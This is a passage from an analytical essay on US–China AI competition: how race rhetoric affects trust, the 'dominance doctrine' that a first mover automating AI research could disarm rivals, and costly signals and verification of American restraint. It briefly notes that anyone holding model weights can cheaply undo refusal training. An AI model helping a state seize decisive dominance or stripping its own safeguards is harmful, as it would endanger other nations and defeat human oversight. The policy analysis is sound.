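The speech therefore lowered the official's trust in Washington by ten percentage points. If Washington had instead made an offer that sincere governments make 60% of the time and insincere ones only 5% of the time, the official's trust would have ended at 92% without the speech and 89% with it. So harsh rhetoric affects trust most when the later offer is also only verbal.

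There is some evidence that race rhetoric matters. Sacks was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If so, the rhetoric did harm by weakening one side of a Chinese debate, which could happen even if nobody in the government changed their mind about American intentions. But this was one unnamed person's impression, and China continued to prepare for AI risks afterwards.

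Transformer also reports that American conservatives criticised Senator Bernie Sanders in 2026 for appearing with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Yet the week after Sanders's appearance, The Wall Street Journal reported that Washington and Beijing were considering official AI talks, led by Bessent. By September they had agreed on a channel for AI incidents. Race rhetoric evidently had not prevented all cooperation, though it may have limited it. Abiri argues that the arms-race narrative reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle".

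Avoiding hostile talk is not enough to win trust either. Yoder notes that in the early 2000s China had done little to challenge the US-led order, but US observers still could not tell what it would do once it was stronger. A hostile China would have had good reason to behave the same way, because cooperation helped it avoid containment and keep growing.

### Would the race happen anyway?

The strongest opposing view is that the talk and the spending have the same causes. The United States and China were already rivals, and AI promises large profits and military advantages. Any government in that position would invest heavily, and its officials would naturally call it a race. Persuading them to stop using the word would then do nothing to slow the spending.

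This objection is to the fifth premise, that the competition would have been milder without the talk. People who disagree about much else support it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh recognised that competition over talent and national ambitions was real. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) criticised the race narrative but added that in practice a race had "long since established itself". CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many AI arms races, because the technology is more like electricity than a weapon and many countries will want it.

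The pressure to race is greatest if the winner takes everything. Amadori and colleagues use the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first country to automate AI research could improve its systems faster than anyone else, turn its lead into new weapons and disarm its opponents with little harm to itself. A government that believed this would have reason to race even if every official in the rival country spoke gently, because proof of hostility could come too late.

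Critics reply that this belief is itself part of the race narrative and may be wrong. An article on the legal website Lawfare argues that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line and that knowledge leaks quickly between competitors. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* observes that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a programming tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, were Chinese. These figures are good evidence against a winner-take-all market today, but weaker evidence about what would happen if AI began to improve itself rapidly, which is the case the dominance doctrine is about.

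The forum post *Counter considerations on AI arms races* questions whether racing would be wise even if the prize were real. It examines the claim that an American drive for decisive AI is the country's best option despite the reactions it would provoke. A drive that looks worthwhile in isolation can leave the country worse off once rivals respond. Washington therefore has reason to take those reactions seriously, but rivals would be reacting to the drive itself, and they might react nearly as strongly if Washington said less about it.

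A third reply is that rivalry may determine whether countries compete but not how. Countries can compete intensely with or without safety rules, incident channels and narrow export controls. Race rhetoric could influence those choices while having little effect on total spending.

It is hard to measure that influence because the suspected causes change together. Werner reports that over roughly two years, AI laboratories shifted from talking about benefits for humanity to talking about competition with China. The shift is not a useful natural experiment because AI also became much more capable in those years, which Werner acknowledges was part of the reason for it. Comparing countries does not help much either. Americans talk more about AI dominance than the Chinese do and spend far more on AI, but they are also richer and can buy the best chips.

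The objection is convincing against the claim that race rhetoric created the competition. Companies had commercial reasons to build AI, and China wanted its own chip industry long before anyone in Washington spoke of winning the AI race. The objection is less convincing against the claim that rhetoric helped shape particular laws and controls, since rivalry and profit don't determine every detail of an export rule.

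### What credible restraint would take

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could reassure a rival that feared for its survival. The worst possibility, which they call "trampling", is that Washington uses a decisive strategic advantage to destroy another country's independence. They think such an advantage may well be impossible, but fear of it might lead a rival to attack first. They define restraint as deciding not to pose such a threat even if AI made it easy.

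Their model, which adapts Fearon's, shows why the usual costly signals work badly here. Suppose that attacking its rival would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one, and that a preventive war would leave either one 50 worse off. If breaking a public promise of restraint carried a penalty of 12, the aggressive government would still gain 88 by attacking, so it would make the promise, wait and then attack. The penalty would have to reach 100 before the promise protected the rival. Both kinds of government would then keep their word, so the rival would be safe without learning which kind it faced.

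Sunk costs are an even worse signal of restraint. The restrained government would accept a sunk cost of up to 50 now to avoid the war. The aggressive one would accept up to 150, because avoiding the war would also preserve its chance of dominance. The government that the rival ought to fear could therefore be more willing to make a costly gesture.

AI makes two familiar problems worse. In what Patell and Guest call the "power shift" problem, a penalty that looks large today could seem trivial to a country that AI had made vastly richer and stronger. In their "type shift" problem, sincere intentions can change because new leaders take office or because great power changes the existing leaders. The table lists some of the measures they discuss.

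| Measure | What the United States would give up | Why a rival might still doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Public promise to respect other countries' sovereignty | Some reputation, if it broke the promise | A dominant country might not need its reputation |
| Rules telling AI models to respect sovereignty | Some military uses of AI | Developers cannot yet make models follow rules reliably |
| More power for Congress over war and covert action | Presidential speed and secrecy | An AI-enabled attack might fall outside the legal definitions |
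| AI chips kept in a foreign country that could seize or destroy them | Control over valuable equipment | A dominant United States might take them back by force |
| Weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack | The ability to strike first | It might trick the sensors or keep other weapons |
| Automatic disabling of key military or financial systems after a first strike | Safety from false alarms | It might build new systems without the trigger |

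The milder measures are politically easier but prove less. For example, a 2014 war powers bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long. An hour-long attack by autonomous systems could fall outside that definition. Some measures could also backfire. If the Pentagon loosened the secrecy rules for AI weapons to reassure China, Chinese officials might infer that such weapons were close.

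Yoder argues that public promises are also weak because voters are often hawkish and may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs were weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent. But Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment that found audience costs strong enough to make assurances credible, so the question is not settled.

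The last three measures would require the greatest sacrifices and are the most speculative. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent for automatic penalties, because it let any participant start a process that restored United Nations sanctions unless the Security Council voted to stop it. But no country has let an automatic system disable its own weapons, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to such a loss of sovereignty today.

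Rendall and colleagues suggest a much less demanding step, sharing research on keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues say that sharing safety research would signal cooperative intentions. However, they also argue that no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. If so, a hostile government would share the research too, and doing so would reveal little about its intentions. Sharing would still be worthwhile because the research would be useful to China whatever the American motive.

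### Why restraint in AI is hard to verify

The surest form of restraint would be to make trampling impossible by building only AI that could not or would not help with it. China would then have to verify that the American systems it could see had the promised limits, and that no other powerful systems were hidden from it.

Checking the known systems is difficult because inspectors might learn how to build better AI from what they saw, so American developers would want to hide some details. A model that passed inspection might not stay safe, because anyone with access to its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. Special hardware might enforce some limits, but it could take several years to develop.

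To rule out secret systems, China would have to track large amounts of American computing power. Even then, a permitted model could help design an unrestricted successor, or make scientific discoveries that engineers later turned into weapons. Banning everything that might contribute to a weapon would also ban much useful research.

Complete proof may be unnecessary, however. A rival would attack only if it thought a decisive advantage was possible, the United States would get one, and the United States would use it for conquest. Suppose Chinese leaders put these chances at 50%, 60% and 50%, each assuming the ones before. They would then see a 15% chance of all three. If restraint measures lowered the last figure to 30%, the overall chance would fall to 9%, which might be enough to prevent an attack if leaders would consider one only above 10%. The reassurance might also need to last only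 until China caught up.

Even diplomacy has some value under such uncertainty. Patell and Guest think private assurances prove little, because a state can give them whether or not it means them. But they think regular meetings give a rival new evidence about whether American aims are changing, and let the two sides negotiate stronger commitments.

Their proposals address the fear of a future attack, which is only part of what might provoke China. Export controls would still leave Chinese companies short of chips even if Washington built respect for sovereignty into every American model. To avoid provoking Beijing over that shortage, Washington would have to change the controls and accept whatever military or commercial advantage China gained from the chips.
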